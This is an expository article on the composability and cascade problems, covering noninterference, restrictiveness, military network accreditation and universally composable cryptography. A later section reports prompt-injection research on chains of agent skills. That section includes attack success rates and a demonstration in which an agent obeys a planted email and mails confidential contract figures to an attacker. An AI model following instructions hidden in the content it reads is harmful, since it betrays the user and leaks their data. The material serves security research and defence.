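# The composability and cascade problems in secure systems and AI agents

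## How secure components can form an insecure system

The composability problem in computer security is that components that each meet a security requirement can form a system that does not meet it. A component is any part that engineers specify or check by itself, such as a computer, a protocol or a program. Composition means connecting components so that the outputs of one become inputs of another. Researchers formulated the problem in the 1980s for military computers, because they hoped to build large systems for classified data from smaller ones they could verify. Cryptographers later found conditions under which a protocol stays secure when combined with other protocols.

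The question has returned with AI agents, which people assemble using parts from different sources. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it act through tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read mail or run code. A skill is an installable package that extends an agent. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents find and load when a task calls for them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that this works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

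### High, low and noninterference

Governments sort secrets into levels, such as confidential, secret and top secret. Two levels are enough for the theory. "High" stands for secret information and the people cleared to see it, and "low" stands for the observers who must not learn it.

The older way to keep high and low information apart was to let a program read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, point out that this rule cannot apply to every program. A file server has to read and write at all levels, so its designers need some other reason to trust it. They must also guard against Trojan horses, programs that do useful work for a high user while passing that user's secrets to an accomplice, and which inspection may not detect. Researchers therefore looked for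 a requirement on a component's whole behavior, namely that its low-level outputs reveal nothing about its high-level inputs.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the best-known version, noninterference, in 1982. It requires that removing the high inputs from any sequence of inputs leave the low outputs unchanged. This makes sense only for deterministic systems, in which the inputs fix the outputs. When several programs run at once, the order of events varies, so one sequence of inputs can lead to many different runs.

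For such systems, the requirement must be about which runs are possible. Ian Sutherland's deducibility security requires that nothing a low observer sees rules out any sequence of high inputs. Daryl McCullough proposed generalized noninterference. As *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines it, inserting or deleting high inputs in a possible run may produce an impossible one, but changing only the high outputs must be enough to make it possible again. The original and corrected runs then have the same low events, so an observer who sees only those events cannot tell which run took place.

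### A device that feedback breaks

A small encryption device shows how such a guarantee can fail. It takes in two high bits, H1 and H2, and draws a random bit R, called the pad. It sends R out on a high line, where an authorized recipient can use it for decryption, and sends out on a low line

L = H1 xor H2 xor R

where xor gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. Whatever H1 and H2 are, R is as likely to flip the result as to leave it alone. L is therefore 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and reveals nothing.

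If a wire connects the high output back to the second input, H2 equals R. This is feedback, where a component's output returns to one of its own inputs, directly or through other components. The two copies of R then cancel, so L equals H1.

| H1 | R | L when H2 = 0 | L when H2 = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third column each value of H1 gives one 0 and one 1, but in the last column the secret appears in the clear. The wire joins one high line to another, so it breaks no rule about levels, and the device works as before. But the proof of secrecy assumed that R had no connection with H1 or H2, and the wire creates one. A Trojan horse on the high side could do the same without rewiring, by copying the pad into H2.

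The leak also depends on timing. If the pad bit comes back one step late, it is combined with a fresh pad bit that it cannot cancel, so the low line still reveals nothing. The leak occurs only if the device emits R before it receives H2.

### McCullough's counterexamples

The failure can occur without ciphers. McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) extended noninterference to nondeterministic systems. They showed that two systems can each satisfy the extended requirement, called generalized noninterference, but violate it when combined. Generalized noninterference is therefore not a hook-up property, which is a requirement that a composed system satisfies whenever all its components do.

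Brackin and colleagues give a simple example against Sutherland's deducibility security. System A receives and sends any number of high signals, then sends a low "stop" signal, followed by a low report of whether the number of high signals before the stop was odd or even. Alone, A's report reveals nothing about its high inputs, because A could always have sent one more high signal and so changed the report. System B behaves the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it. When the two are connected so that each one's high outputs go to the other and A's stop signal goes to B, both count every high signal that passes between them. Any difference between their reports can then come only from high inputs from outside the pair, so a low observer who compares the reports learns whether the number of those inputs was odd or even.

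*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) retells McCullough's own, subtler example against generalized noninterference. Each of two systems eventually answers every high input with a high output. When a low "cancel" signal passes through, a system with no unanswered high input may either emit the low message "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. Neither system leaks on its own under the definition, because the message is compatible with any number of high inputs, provided all have been answered, and silence is compatible with none. But if each system's high outputs are sent to the other as high inputs, a single high input circulates forever, because each answer is a new input for the other system. One of the two systems then always has an unanswered high input when the cancel signal passes, so they cannot both emit the message. An observer who sees the message from both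 systems therefore knows that no high input came in.

McLean also gave an example in which the connection creates a leak rather than widening an existing one. Suppose that an idle system emits the message half the time, and that each system alone works so fast that a Trojan horse can never find it with an unanswered input. Each system alone then has zero capacity to carry a signal from high to low. In the connected pair, both messages appear a quarter of the time when the Trojan horse blocks high input, and never when it lets one input circulate. By McLean's calculation, this gives a channel of about 0.17 bits per symbol.

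### Why the usual rules of composition do not apply

Engineers have dependable rules for composing other kinds of requirement. One kind is a safety property, which requires that some bad thing never happens. An example is "no writing to the network after reading a file". A system satisfies this rule if every run does, so one can check each run separately. Safety properties compose well because, in any run of a composed system, one component's events form a run that the component could have had by itself. If all of the component's own runs satisfy the rule, so does its part of every composed run.

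Noninterference, by contrast, permits a given run only if the system also has certain other runs, with the same low events but different high inputs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties" in their paper of that title. Another example is an average response time of under a second across all runs, since no single run can show whether the system meets it. For the same reason, a complete log of one run cannot establish noninterference.

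Connecting systems removes runs, because only the component runs that fit together remain. This can violate a requirement that certain runs exist. In the cancel example, each system has runs that contain both a high input and the message, but no two of them fit together. McLean uses the removal of runs to prove that requirements of this kind are not properties of single runs. A system in which every conceivable run is possible satisfies them trivially. Removing runs until each high input reappears as the next low output makes the system violate them, although every remaining run was possible before. The composition principle of Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, which covers safety properties and requirements that something good eventually happens, therefore does not apply directly.

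The same fact causes trouble within a single component. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit meets this specification but leaks the secret.

### Restrictiveness

McCullough's remedy was a stronger requirement called restrictiveness. He modeled a component as a state machine, which changes state as it receives inputs and emits outputs. Two states look the same to a low-level user if they differ only in high-level information, and two sequences of events look the same if they contain the same low-level events in the same order. As Brackin and colleagues formulate it, a machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions.

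1. It accepts every input in every state.
2. Suppose states s and t look alike, and a sequence of inputs takes the machine from s to s′. Then any sequence of inputs that looks like the first can take it from t to some state that looks like s′.
3. Suppose s and t look alike, and the machine can go from s to s′ while emitting some outputs. Then from t it can emit outputs that look like those, and reach a state that looks like s′.

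The second condition imposes most of the restriction. Low cannot see high inputs, so a high input must not change the state in any way that low could ever notice. A low input must lead from states that look alike to low to states that also look alike, whether or not high inputs arrived just before it. Outputs are less constrained. Where one state would emit a high output, a state that looks like it may emit a different one, several, or none, as long as the low outputs match.

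System B in the odd-and-even example fails. If a high input arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send a balancing signal, and its report changes. The encryption device also fails if it emits R before taking in H2, because H2 then determines the next low output. It passes if it takes in both bits before drawing the pad, and the feedback loop that breaks security then cannot form.

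The proof that restrictiveness survives hook-up is short. Call two states of the composed system alike if they are alike in each component. If two states are alike, they remain so after inputs from outside, because each component handles its own share under the second condition. Suppose component A emits an output in one of two states that are alike. By the third condition, A can produce a matching output in the other, perhaps with different high signals mixed in. Some of those signals go to B as inputs. B's inputs in the two cases look the same to low users, so by the second condition B ends in states that are alike, and so does the pair. Under generalized noninterference, the extra high signals might force B to adjust its own high outputs, which would go back to A and force a further adjustment. In a restrictive system, B can accept them without any adjustment. *A hookup theorem for multilevel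 security* (McCullough, 1990) recommended the property because it limits what users can infer and because it composes.

### Which connections preserve which requirements

Restrictiveness is a strict condition, and later researchers studied how far designers could relax it if they also limited how components connect. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. They also gave a method of composition that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

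McLean had reached a similar conclusion about feedback within a general theory. Under many of these requirements, any two runs of a system can be combined into a third, which takes, for example, its high inputs from the first and its low events from the second. The requirements differ in what the third run must copy. This common form let McLean work out which connections preserve each requirement. Separability, in the table, means that any high history can accompany any low history. Noninference means that erasing all the high events from a run leaves a possible run.

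| Requirement | Side by side | In series | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | survives | survives | survives |
| Noninference | survives | survives | survives |
| Generalized noninterference | survives | survives | depends on the systems |
| Restrictiveness | survives | survives | survives |

When two systems are connected in series, the first system's output only has to be acceptable input for the second. With feedback, the second system's output must also be acceptable input for the first, so far fewer pairs of runs are compatible.

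The two simple requirements that survive every form of composition, separability and noninference, have drawbacks. Separability forbids low events from affecting high ones, so it excludes a harmless system that records low activity in a high audit file. Noninference is too strict for systems that produce high outputs without high inputs. It is too lax in other cases, because an added high input may still change what low users see. Zakinthinos and Lee later proposed the perfect security property as a compromise that lets low events influence high ones. They proved that it composes and that any weaker requirement lets some information pass from high to low.

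Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) unifies most of these results under a single lemma, which merges a run of one component with a run of another. Changing one component's high inputs requires corrections elsewhere in its run, and the conditions for merging depend on where those corrections spread. They may leave the other component unaffected, affect it in one direction only, or pass back and forth. If they pass back and forth, a component must also be able to accept a high input immediately before a low one without first sending a compensating message. Mantel used the lemma to find a requirement that is preserved however the components are connected and is weaker than forward correctability, which an earlier author had thought the weakest condition of its kind.

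### Does restrictiveness settle the matter?

For the systems it covers, the hook-up theorem solves the problem. It states what every component must satisfy, and whoever builds or buys components can insist on it. Only components that handle both high and low information need a proof. Brackin and colleagues note that a program confined to one level, which receives only from that level or below and sends only to that level or above, is automatically restrictive, even if it is a Trojan horse.

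However, many of those components exist to let some high information out, such as a program that strips names from a file before release. Such a component breaks the second condition by design, so the theorem doesn't apply to any system that contains it. Shared services also fit the theorem poorly. A program that asks a file server for a file and waits for the answer may delay low work because of a high request, and the level of the answer isn't directly tied to the level of the request. Brackin and colleagues needed two further variants of restrictiveness to handle shared resources.

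The definition of restrictiveness also leaves out probability. A component that shows low observers a secret bit correctly 99 times in 100, and wrongly the other time, can be restrictive because both outputs remain possible whatever the secret is. Yet anyone watching it will soon learn the secret. A proof about a specification also doesn't automatically hold for the finished program, because restrictiveness is one of the requirements that an implementation can break by removing runs.

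Finally, the theorem assumes that each component has the property. Evaluators of military equipment instead worked with degrees of confidence. The cascade problem arises when someone connects systems in which they had limited confidence.

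## The cascade problem, from military networks to agent skills

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense graded computers in seven classes, which from weakest to strongest were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A higher class justified more trust, so the department could put more sensitive data on the machine or let people with lower clearances use it, but no class meant that a computer was unbreakable. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, set the minimum class for each degree of risk. *The Cascade Vulnerability Problem for Open Distributed Systems* (Gritzalis, Katsikas and Spinellis, 1997) reprints its table for open environments. A computer that held Secret data and had users cleared only to Confidential needed class B1. A computer that held Top Secret data needed B2 if it had users cleared only to Secret, and B3 if it had users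 cleared only to Confidential.

A cascade problem arises when a network brings together data and users that this table would not allow on any of the individual machines.

### Accreditation ranges and penetration resistance

The US National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987) applied the department's criteria to networks. Its Appendix C covers networks too mixed for a single grade. Officials give each computer in such a network an accreditation range, the set of secrecy levels they trust it to keep apart and to label correctly on anything it sends out. The center's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (1990) gives the example of a class C2 computer that holds both Secret and Confidential files. Officials do not trust it to keep the two levels apart, so its range is Secret alone, and everything it sends out is labeled Secret until a person reviews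 it. A B3 computer with Top Secret, Secret and Confidential files could have all three levels as its range.

Appendix C also has an Interconnection Rule, which allows a computer to send information only to a machine whose range includes that information's level or a higher one. Each computer needs only the ranges of its immediate neighbors to apply the rule, but cascades depend on the whole network, so the rule does not prevent them. Stephen Walker and James Anderson had separately raised this concern at a Defense Department workshop in 1985.

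Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, measured the danger of a leak and the strength of a computer on the same scale. The risk index R(a, b) measures the danger of information at level a coming out at level b, and is zero if b is at least as high as a. A computer's penetration resistance is the largest risk index that officials could soundly allow for it. Its actual accreditation range may be narrower than its resistance would justify.

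### Two definitions and an example

According to Appendix C, a cascade problem exists if an attacker can use network connections to leak information across a wider range of levels than the accreditation range of any system the attacker must defeat. Under Millen's definition, the problem exists if the leak's risk index is greater than the combined penetration resistance of the systems the attacker must defeat.

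The two definitions differ when a computer is secure enough for a wider range of levels than it handles. Suppose a machine fit for Top Secret to Confidential handles only Top Secret and Secret. It can still be part of a cascade under the 1987 wording, even though it is hard enough to break, but not under Millen's. Under Millen's definition, engineers can therefore fix a cascade by installing a stronger machine with the same range. Appendix C also recommends this fix, although the cascade would remain under its own verbal definition.

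In a simple example, system A holds Top Secret and Secret information, system B holds Secret and Confidential information, and a link carries Secret information between them. An attacker plants a Trojan horse in A that relabels a Top Secret file as Secret. The file crosses the link, which accepts anything with that label. A second Trojan horse in B then relabels the file as Confidential, and people with only a Confidential clearance can read it.

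Millen uses risk indices of 2 for a leak from Top Secret to Secret, 1 for Secret to Confidential, and 3 for Top Secret to Confidential. If each system is just strong enough for its own range, A has resistance 2 and B has resistance 1.

| Leak | Resistance | Risk index | Cascade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret to Secret, inside A | 2 | 2 | No |
| Secret to Confidential, inside B | 1 | 1 | No |
| Top Secret in A to Confidential in B | max(2, 1) = 2 | 3 | Yes |
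| The same, with a stronger A | max(3, 1) = 3 | 3 | No |

Millen treats a path as only as hard as its hardest step, so the third row has resistance 2. In the last row, engineers replace A with a system trusted from Top Secret to Confidential. Every downgrade inside that system has resistance 3, including the one from Top Secret to Secret. Strengthening B to resistance 3 would work equally well.

### Finding cascades

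In a large network, a cascade may run through many machines. Millen finds cascades with a version of the shortest-path search that route planners use. The search runs on a graph with one point for each level that each system handles, such as (A, Secret), and arrows that show where information can move.

- A network link joins two systems at the same level and costs 0.
- A move to a higher level inside a system also costs 0, because the rules allow it.
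- A move to a lower level inside a system costs that system's penetration resistance.

The resistance of a path is the largest cost along it, and the program looks for the path of least resistance between every two points. It starts with the single arrows, then allows the points as stopovers, one at a time. When it allows point k, it updates the resistance P(i, j) from each point i to each point j:

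P(i, j) becomes min( P(i, j), max( P(i, k), P(k, j) ) )

The algorithm keeps the old path from i to j unless a detour through k is easier. At the end, it compares each path's resistance with the risk index of a leak from i's level to j's. There is a cascade wherever the resistance is smaller than the risk index.

The graph can mislead if it shows only the physical wiring. Suppose A and B exchange Secret information through a pair of encryption devices, over a line approved only for Confidential. The devices turn Secret text into ciphertext that may travel at the lower level, so they have a wide accreditation range and a very high resistance. Because the devices deliver Secret text from A to B when they work correctly, the attacker only has to defeat A and B. On a wiring diagram, the attacker would appear to need to defeat one of the devices too. Millen therefore adds a direct link between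 A and B.

The nesting condition is a quicker test that doesn't require a graph. A network meets it if, for every two systems, the accreditation ranges share no level or one range contains the other. If every level ranks above or below every other, a network that meets the condition has no cascade. A and B fail the test because they share Secret and each has a level that the other lacks. But they would fail even if no link joined them, so failing the test only means that the full search is needed.

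Many military labels also carry categories, which restrict a document to people working on a certain subject. These labels can't all be ranked in a single order, because Secret on subject X is neither above nor below Secret on subject Y. Millen constructed a network of three systems that meets the nesting condition but still has a cascade. The first system downgrades Top Secret information on X to Secret on X. The middle system relabels it as Secret on X and Y together, which counts as a legal upgrade. The last system downgrades it to Confidential on Y. The middle system has the widest range, but the attacker never has to defeat it. The path has a resistance of 2, against a risk index of 4. Leonard Monk, Millen's colleague at the MITRE Corporation, generalized the nesting condition to cover such labels.

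### Networks inside networks

It would save much work to analyze a network once and afterwards treat it as a single system. Millen showed that this can hide a cascade. Suppose network X joins A to a strong system D, which officials trust from Top Secret to Confidential. X has no cascade, since only D holds Confidential information and D has resistance 3. Engineers now record X as one system with a range from Top Secret to Confidential and connect it to B. Their simplified diagram shows no cascade, because X appears to have resistance 3 throughout. The detailed diagram contains this path:

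(A, Top Secret) → (A, Secret) → (D, Secret) → (B, Secret) → (B, Confidential)

D passes the file on without lowering its label, so its strength does not add to the path's resistance. The attacker only has to defeat A and B, so the path has a resistance of 2 against a risk index of 3. This is the original cascade with an extra machine in the middle. Routing all outside connections through the strongest machine does not help either, because D is already that machine.

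Millen proved that the shortcut is safe if every system in the network that handles several levels is strong enough for the network's range. Any downgrade inside the network then meets at least the resistance that the simplified diagram shows. X fails this requirement because its range requires resistance 3 and A has only 2. As with restrictiveness, engineers can reason about the whole from its parts only if they require more of each part than it would need on its own.

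### Whether two weak systems can equal a strong one

The rule that a path is only as hard as its hardest step is a worst-case assumption. Gritzalis and colleagues explain that it means an attacker who has broken one machine can easily break every other machine with the same grade or a lower one. A real attacker needs flaws in both systems and malicious programs that cooperate across the network. Millen accepts that this is harder than breaking either system alone, but for the network to be secure, it must also be as hard as breaking one system fit for the full range.

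T. M. P. Lee argued in 1989 that it could be. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each system, and the flaws in one have no connection with the flaws in the other, the chance of breaking both is 1 in 10,000. Lee's model treated this in terms of the total threat t that a system can withstand. In the version that Gritzalis and colleagues give, a B2 system has the probability density a·e^(−bt) for being broken at t. This is highest at t = 0, so some systems give way almost at once. An attacker who faces two of them must divide the effort, with x going to one and t − x to the other. Adding up all the possible divisions gives

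∫₀ᵗ a·e^(−bx) · a·e^(−b(t−x)) dx = a²·t·e^(−bt)

which is zero at t = 0, so quick successes against the pair are rare. Lee concluded that two B2 systems in a row resist about as well as one B3 system, or better. If that is right, A and B would together be fit for Top Secret to Confidential once both reached class B2.

The argument assumes that the systems' flaws are independent, which Lee conceded is hard to demonstrate in practice. Two computers may run the same operating system, or separate implementations of one faulty design, so an attacker who finds one flaw can break into both. The attacker also doesn't need physical access to both sites, because malicious software can spread as viruses do.

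Whether the example has a cascade depends on the rule for combining the risk indices. Gritzalis and colleagues note that an algorithm by Fitch and Hoffman can add up the effort needed to defeat the systems on a path. Adding the risk indices above gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the cascade disappears. However, these indices were made for ranking risks, and their sum may not measure an attacker's work. Without evidence that the flaws are independent, taking the maximum is safer, though it leads to some unnecessary repairs.

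Some people objected that staff already carried tapes between unconnected computers, and nobody treated that as a cascade. Millen answered that if such transfers are routine, they may be a reason to worry about cascades between those computers too.

### Removing a cascade

Computers can detect cascades quickly but cannot easily work out the best repair. Horton's 1993 detection method, the fastest in the 1997 review, takes a number of steps proportional to a·n³, where n is the number of systems and a is the number of levels. It does not handle categories, and it reports only some of the pairs of systems that cascades connect. But every unreported cascade contains a reported one, so repairing the reported cascades repairs them all.

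Choosing the cheapest set of upgrades is NP-complete. This means that a proposed repair is easy to check, but no known method quickly finds the cheapest one for every network. Engineers can treat each possible upgrade as a yes-or-no choice and minimize the total cost while requiring at least one upgrade on every cascading path. According to Gritzalis and colleagues, standard techniques for such problems give acceptable solutions.

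Besides upgrading, the *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* suggests keeping unexamined software off the machines and cutting unneeded links. If an intermediate computer only forwards traffic between two others, end-to-end encryption can keep it from reading that traffic. Encryption doesn't help with A and B, because they have to read each other's Secret information.

### Dangerous chains of agent skills

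Marketplaces for agent skills also inspect each skill separately. ClawHub, for example, scans a skill's scripts and declared permissions and labels the skill clean if it passes. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,598 skills with that label and searched for combinations that an attacker could exploit.

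Their program, KnotScryer, summarizes what each skill takes in, produces and does. It draws an arrow from one skill's output to another's input only if the data types fit, the agent can see the output and supply the input, and the skills' files contain evidence for both. It then looks for paths that lead to harm, such as private data reaching an unauthorized network connection or untrusted content reaching the agent's instructions. It discards a path if some step cleans the data or requires explicit authorization. After further checks, including a review by a language model, 612 chains remained.

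Li and colleagues tested all the chains on an isolated network, using three agent frameworks and three models. They planted content in a third-party source that the first skill in a chain would read, such as a web page or a mailbox, and gave the agent a generic task that called only for the first skill. An attack succeeded if the agent went on to run the chain's last, dangerous skill on its own. Each combination of framework and model had at most two tries per chain, and the chain counted as working if either try succeeded. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked.

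| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.5 produced both the lowest and the highest figure, so the framework matters a great deal. Li and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lower average to a gateway that handles some skill calls and to its protection against certain network requests. These features cannot fully explain the difference, because attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded most often on OpenClaw.

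In a separate demonstration, an agent had one skill for reading mail and another for sending it. The user asked it to check the mailbox and deal with whatever needed attention. One message contained confidential contract figures. Another, from an attacker posing as a business partner, asked for the figures and named the sending skill. The agent read both messages and mailed the figures to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send the data.

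### How common the danger is

The 79.2% figure covers chains that a program had already flagged as dangerous. With GLM-5.1, attacks succeeded on 85.6% of those chains, but on only 16.5% and 18.2% of random candidates from two simpler matching methods. This comparison is imperfect because the simpler methods drew on a smaller set of popular skills. Li and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds because more tries might have produced more successes. But an attack counted as successful if either of two tries worked, so the rates may overstate how often a single try succeeds.

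The total of 612 chains overstates the support for the claim that inspecting single skills misses the danger. Li and colleagues compared their chains with the results of a second scanner, made by Cisco. Only 84 chains were made up entirely of skills that this scanner labeled safe. Another 522 contained at least one skill that it flagged, and labels were missing or incomplete for the other 6. A user who avoided the flagged skills would therefore have avoided most of the chains, though the scanner's warnings apply to single skills and don't show the route from one to another.

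KnotScryer found only 13 chains among the 1,062 popular skills, those with at least 20 stars or 1,500 downloads. All 13 worked with GLM-5.1 on at least one framework. The study counts combinations available in a marketplace, but a chain endangers only people who install all of its skills. However, KnotScryer may miss chains because it doesn't follow data that skills exchange through shared files or settings.

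*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) also found that automatic searches raise many false alarms. After human review, it estimated that 18.2% of the scanner's matches between a pair of skills and a risk pattern were real risks, which is still about 14,000 in one registry. In another test, which kept a request fixed and varied the installed skills, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The paper concluded that the skills determine what an agent can do and the model determines whether the agent does it. This fits the mail demonstration, where the attack needed both a sending skill and a model that would use it for the attacker.

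### Where the parallel fails

Like a cascade, a chain of skills is a path through parts that passed inspection separately, and finding it requires examining the whole collection. But to exploit a cascade, an attacker must defeat every system along the path that lowers a label. In the mail case, the attacker defeated neither skill. Both worked as their developers intended, one reading mail and the other sending it, and the agent carried the data between them. The encryption devices in Millen's example are a closer match, because they also deliver the attacker's information while working correctly.

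Stronger parts therefore help less here. A B3 computer adds resistance to a path because it is harder to break, but a flawless mail sender still sends whatever the agent gives it. The resistance has to come from the model or from the framework that controls its actions. Lee's argument also provides little reassurance. Two computers may have unrelated flaws, but when a single model decides every step of a chain, deceiving it once may be enough to complete the attack.

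Skills can also affect each other without passing on secrets. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes attacks in which an earlier skill produces an endorsement, an audit finding or a sign of authorization that the agent relies on when deciding on a later action. Accreditation ranges do not cover this danger because they concern who may read information, not whether it should be believed.

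## Universal composability and comparison with an ideal system

In some sealed-bid auctions the lowest bid wins. Nobody should see a bid before all the bids are in or be able to change one afterwards. Bidders can arrange this with a commitment protocol, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. A bidder first publishes a value that must hide the bid, and later opens it by revealing the bid. The protocol must also be binding, which means that the bidder can open the value to only one bid.

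Pedersen's commitment scheme of 1991 meets both requirements. All the bidders know two elements, g and h, of a large mathematical group. To commit to a bid x, a bidder picks a random number r and publishes

c = g^x · h^r

Because r is random, c reveals nothing about x. To open c to a different bid, the bidder would have to find the power of g that equals h, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

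Suppose the first bidder commits to 100 by publishing g^100 · h^r. A rival who knows neither the bid nor r multiplies this by g^−1 and publishes the result, g^99 · h^r, as its own commitment. Once the first bidder opens the commitment by revealing 100 and r, the rival reveals 99 and the same r, and wins with the lower bid. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* describes the same trick with a bid raised by one. The scheme remains secret and binding, but the auction fails because the bids are not independent, a concern that arises only when there are two commitments.

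Cryptographers have designed non-malleable schemes, in which nobody can turn one commitment into a related one. But the usual guarantee applies only when all the bidders use the same scheme. A rival could announce a different scheme, in which committing to x means committing to x + 1 under the first bidder's scheme. The rival then copies the first bidder's commitment unchanged. If the first bidder opens it to reveal a bid of 100, the rival can reuse that opening to reveal a bid of 99.

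### Attacks that use one run against another

Canetti gives an example in which two parties agree on a secret key k. Under an odd extra rule in their protocol, a party that receives a message answers "yes" if it contains the correct key and "no" otherwise. The rule is harmless by itself, because an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key. Suppose the parties then use the key to encrypt an order, either "buy" or "sell", by sending c = k xor order. The attacker computes c xor "buy" and submits the result as a guess at the key. A "yes" means the order was "buy", and a "no" means it was "sell".

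Two runs of a single protocol can also interfere. In another of Canetti's examples, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret, without revealing it. The prover then sends a puzzle that only provers can solve. The verifier replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of its own. If the solution is right, the prover reveals the secret, and otherwise it solves the verifier's puzzle. This is safe in a single run, but a verifier with two runs open can submit the second run's puzzle as its own in the first, receive the solution, and use it in the second to obtain the secret. As with the feedback loops that break generalized noninterference, information flows from one component to another and back before either has finished.

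### The real world and the ideal world

Canetti proposed a definition of security that rules out such attacks in *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (2000) and presented it the next year in *Universally Composable Security* (2001). It builds on an idea of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson from 1987, which is to compare a protocol with an imagined trusted party that does the same job. The comparison has these parts:

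- In the real world, the parties run a protocol π. An adversary A attacks it, with some control over the network and over any corrupt parties.
- In the ideal world, the parties hand their inputs to an ideal functionality F, a trusted party that performs the task perfectly. For commitment, F records the committer's value, tells the receiver only that a value exists, and reveals it when the committer asks.
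- A simulator S takes the adversary's place in the ideal world. It learns only what F discloses, but it must imitate everything that A could show to an outsider.
- An environment E represents everything else, including users and other protocols. It chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and exchanges messages with A or S at any time. It ends by outputting one bit, its guess about which world it is in.

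Protocol π "UC-realizes" F, where UC stands for "universally composable", if for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that every efficient E satisfies

| Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S] | ≤ ε

Here ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter (such as the key length) grows. A simulator could then achieve against F whatever an attacker can achieve against π. In the ideal auction, the rival must give F a number knowing only that a competitor has bid, so it has no way to bid one less than the competitor.

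An earlier definition by Canetti was equivalent to one in which the environment communicates with the adversary only before the protocol starts and after it ends. That definition is enough if protocols never overlap. Letting them communicate throughout the protocol covers overlapping runs, but makes proofs much harder. In many older proofs, the simulator rewinds the adversary to an earlier point and tries a different message, but it cannot rewind the environment, which represents the rest of the world.

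### The composition theorem

Let ρ be a larger protocol, such as an auction, that calls F any number of times, possibly at once. Write ρ^(F→π) for the same protocol with a run of π in place of each call to F. The theorem is:

If π UC-realizes F, then ρ^(F→π) UC-emulates ρ.

No efficient environment can distinguish an auction that uses the real commitment protocol from one that uses perfect envelopes. Designers can therefore prove the auction secure with perfect envelopes, prove the commitment protocol secure separately, and combine the results. If ρ realizes some larger ideal G, so does the composed protocol. Designers can then use the composed protocol inside a larger one. One technical condition is that only the top-level programs of π may exchange inputs and outputs with other protocols.

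The proof replaces one instance at a time. Suppose ρ calls F m times. Let H₀ be the system in which all the calls go to F, H₁ the system in which π handles the first call, and so on up to Hₘ, in which π handles them all. If some environment E can distinguish H₀ from Hₘ, it must also distinguish some neighboring pair, Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ, which differ in a single instance. A new environment can run E, ρ and all the other instances inside itself, and connect only that one instance to the outside. E then interacts with Hᵢ if the outside instance is π, and with Hᵢ₋₁ if it is F. The new environment can therefore distinguish a single run of π from F, which contradicts the assumption about π.

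The argument works because the definition covers every efficient environment, including one that contains the rest of the system. Like restrictiveness, universal composability is a stronger requirement than a component would need by itself. Canetti showed that no weaker requirement is enough, because any protocol that keeps its basic security inside every larger protocol already meets the UC definition.

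### How errors add up

If each replacement changes the environment's chance of outputting 1 by at most ε, then m replacements change it by at most mε. A thousand instances with an error of 2^−40 each therefore add up to at most about 2^−30, or one in a billion. The errors don't have to be independent, as they do in Lee's argument about two weak computers in a row. But each ε must hold against an attacker with enough computing power to run the rest of the system.

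Small errors stay small under this rule, but moderate ones do not. If 70 independent steps each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.505

or about half. To keep the total below 1%, each step could fail only about once in 7,000 times. Cryptographers can usually make ε smaller by choosing longer keys. Developers of AI agents have no comparable setting for how often a language model obeys a hidden instruction.

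### The need for trusted setup

Many tasks have no protocol that meets a definition this strict unless the parties get outside help. For example, *Universally Composable Commitments* (Canetti and Fischlin, 2001) proved that no protocol involving only a committer and a receiver can realize ideal commitment without trusted setup, if the protocol can finish when both are honest.

Their proof uses the simulator to break the protocol. The environment picks a secret bit b and runs the honest committer's program itself, while the adversary, which controls the committer, only passes the messages on. In the ideal world, the simulator receives these messages and must give F a bit before the opening. To avoid detection, it has to work out b from the messages without rewinding. But if it can, a dishonest receiver could run the same simulator on an honest committer's messages and learn the bit early,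 so the protocol would not keep the bit secret.

Canetti reports similar results for joint coin tossing and for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier of a claim and reveal nothing else. But standard forms of encryption and digital signature do meet the definition, as does IKEv2, a key-exchange protocol for internet traffic. If most of the participants are honest, protocols that meet it exist for practically any task.

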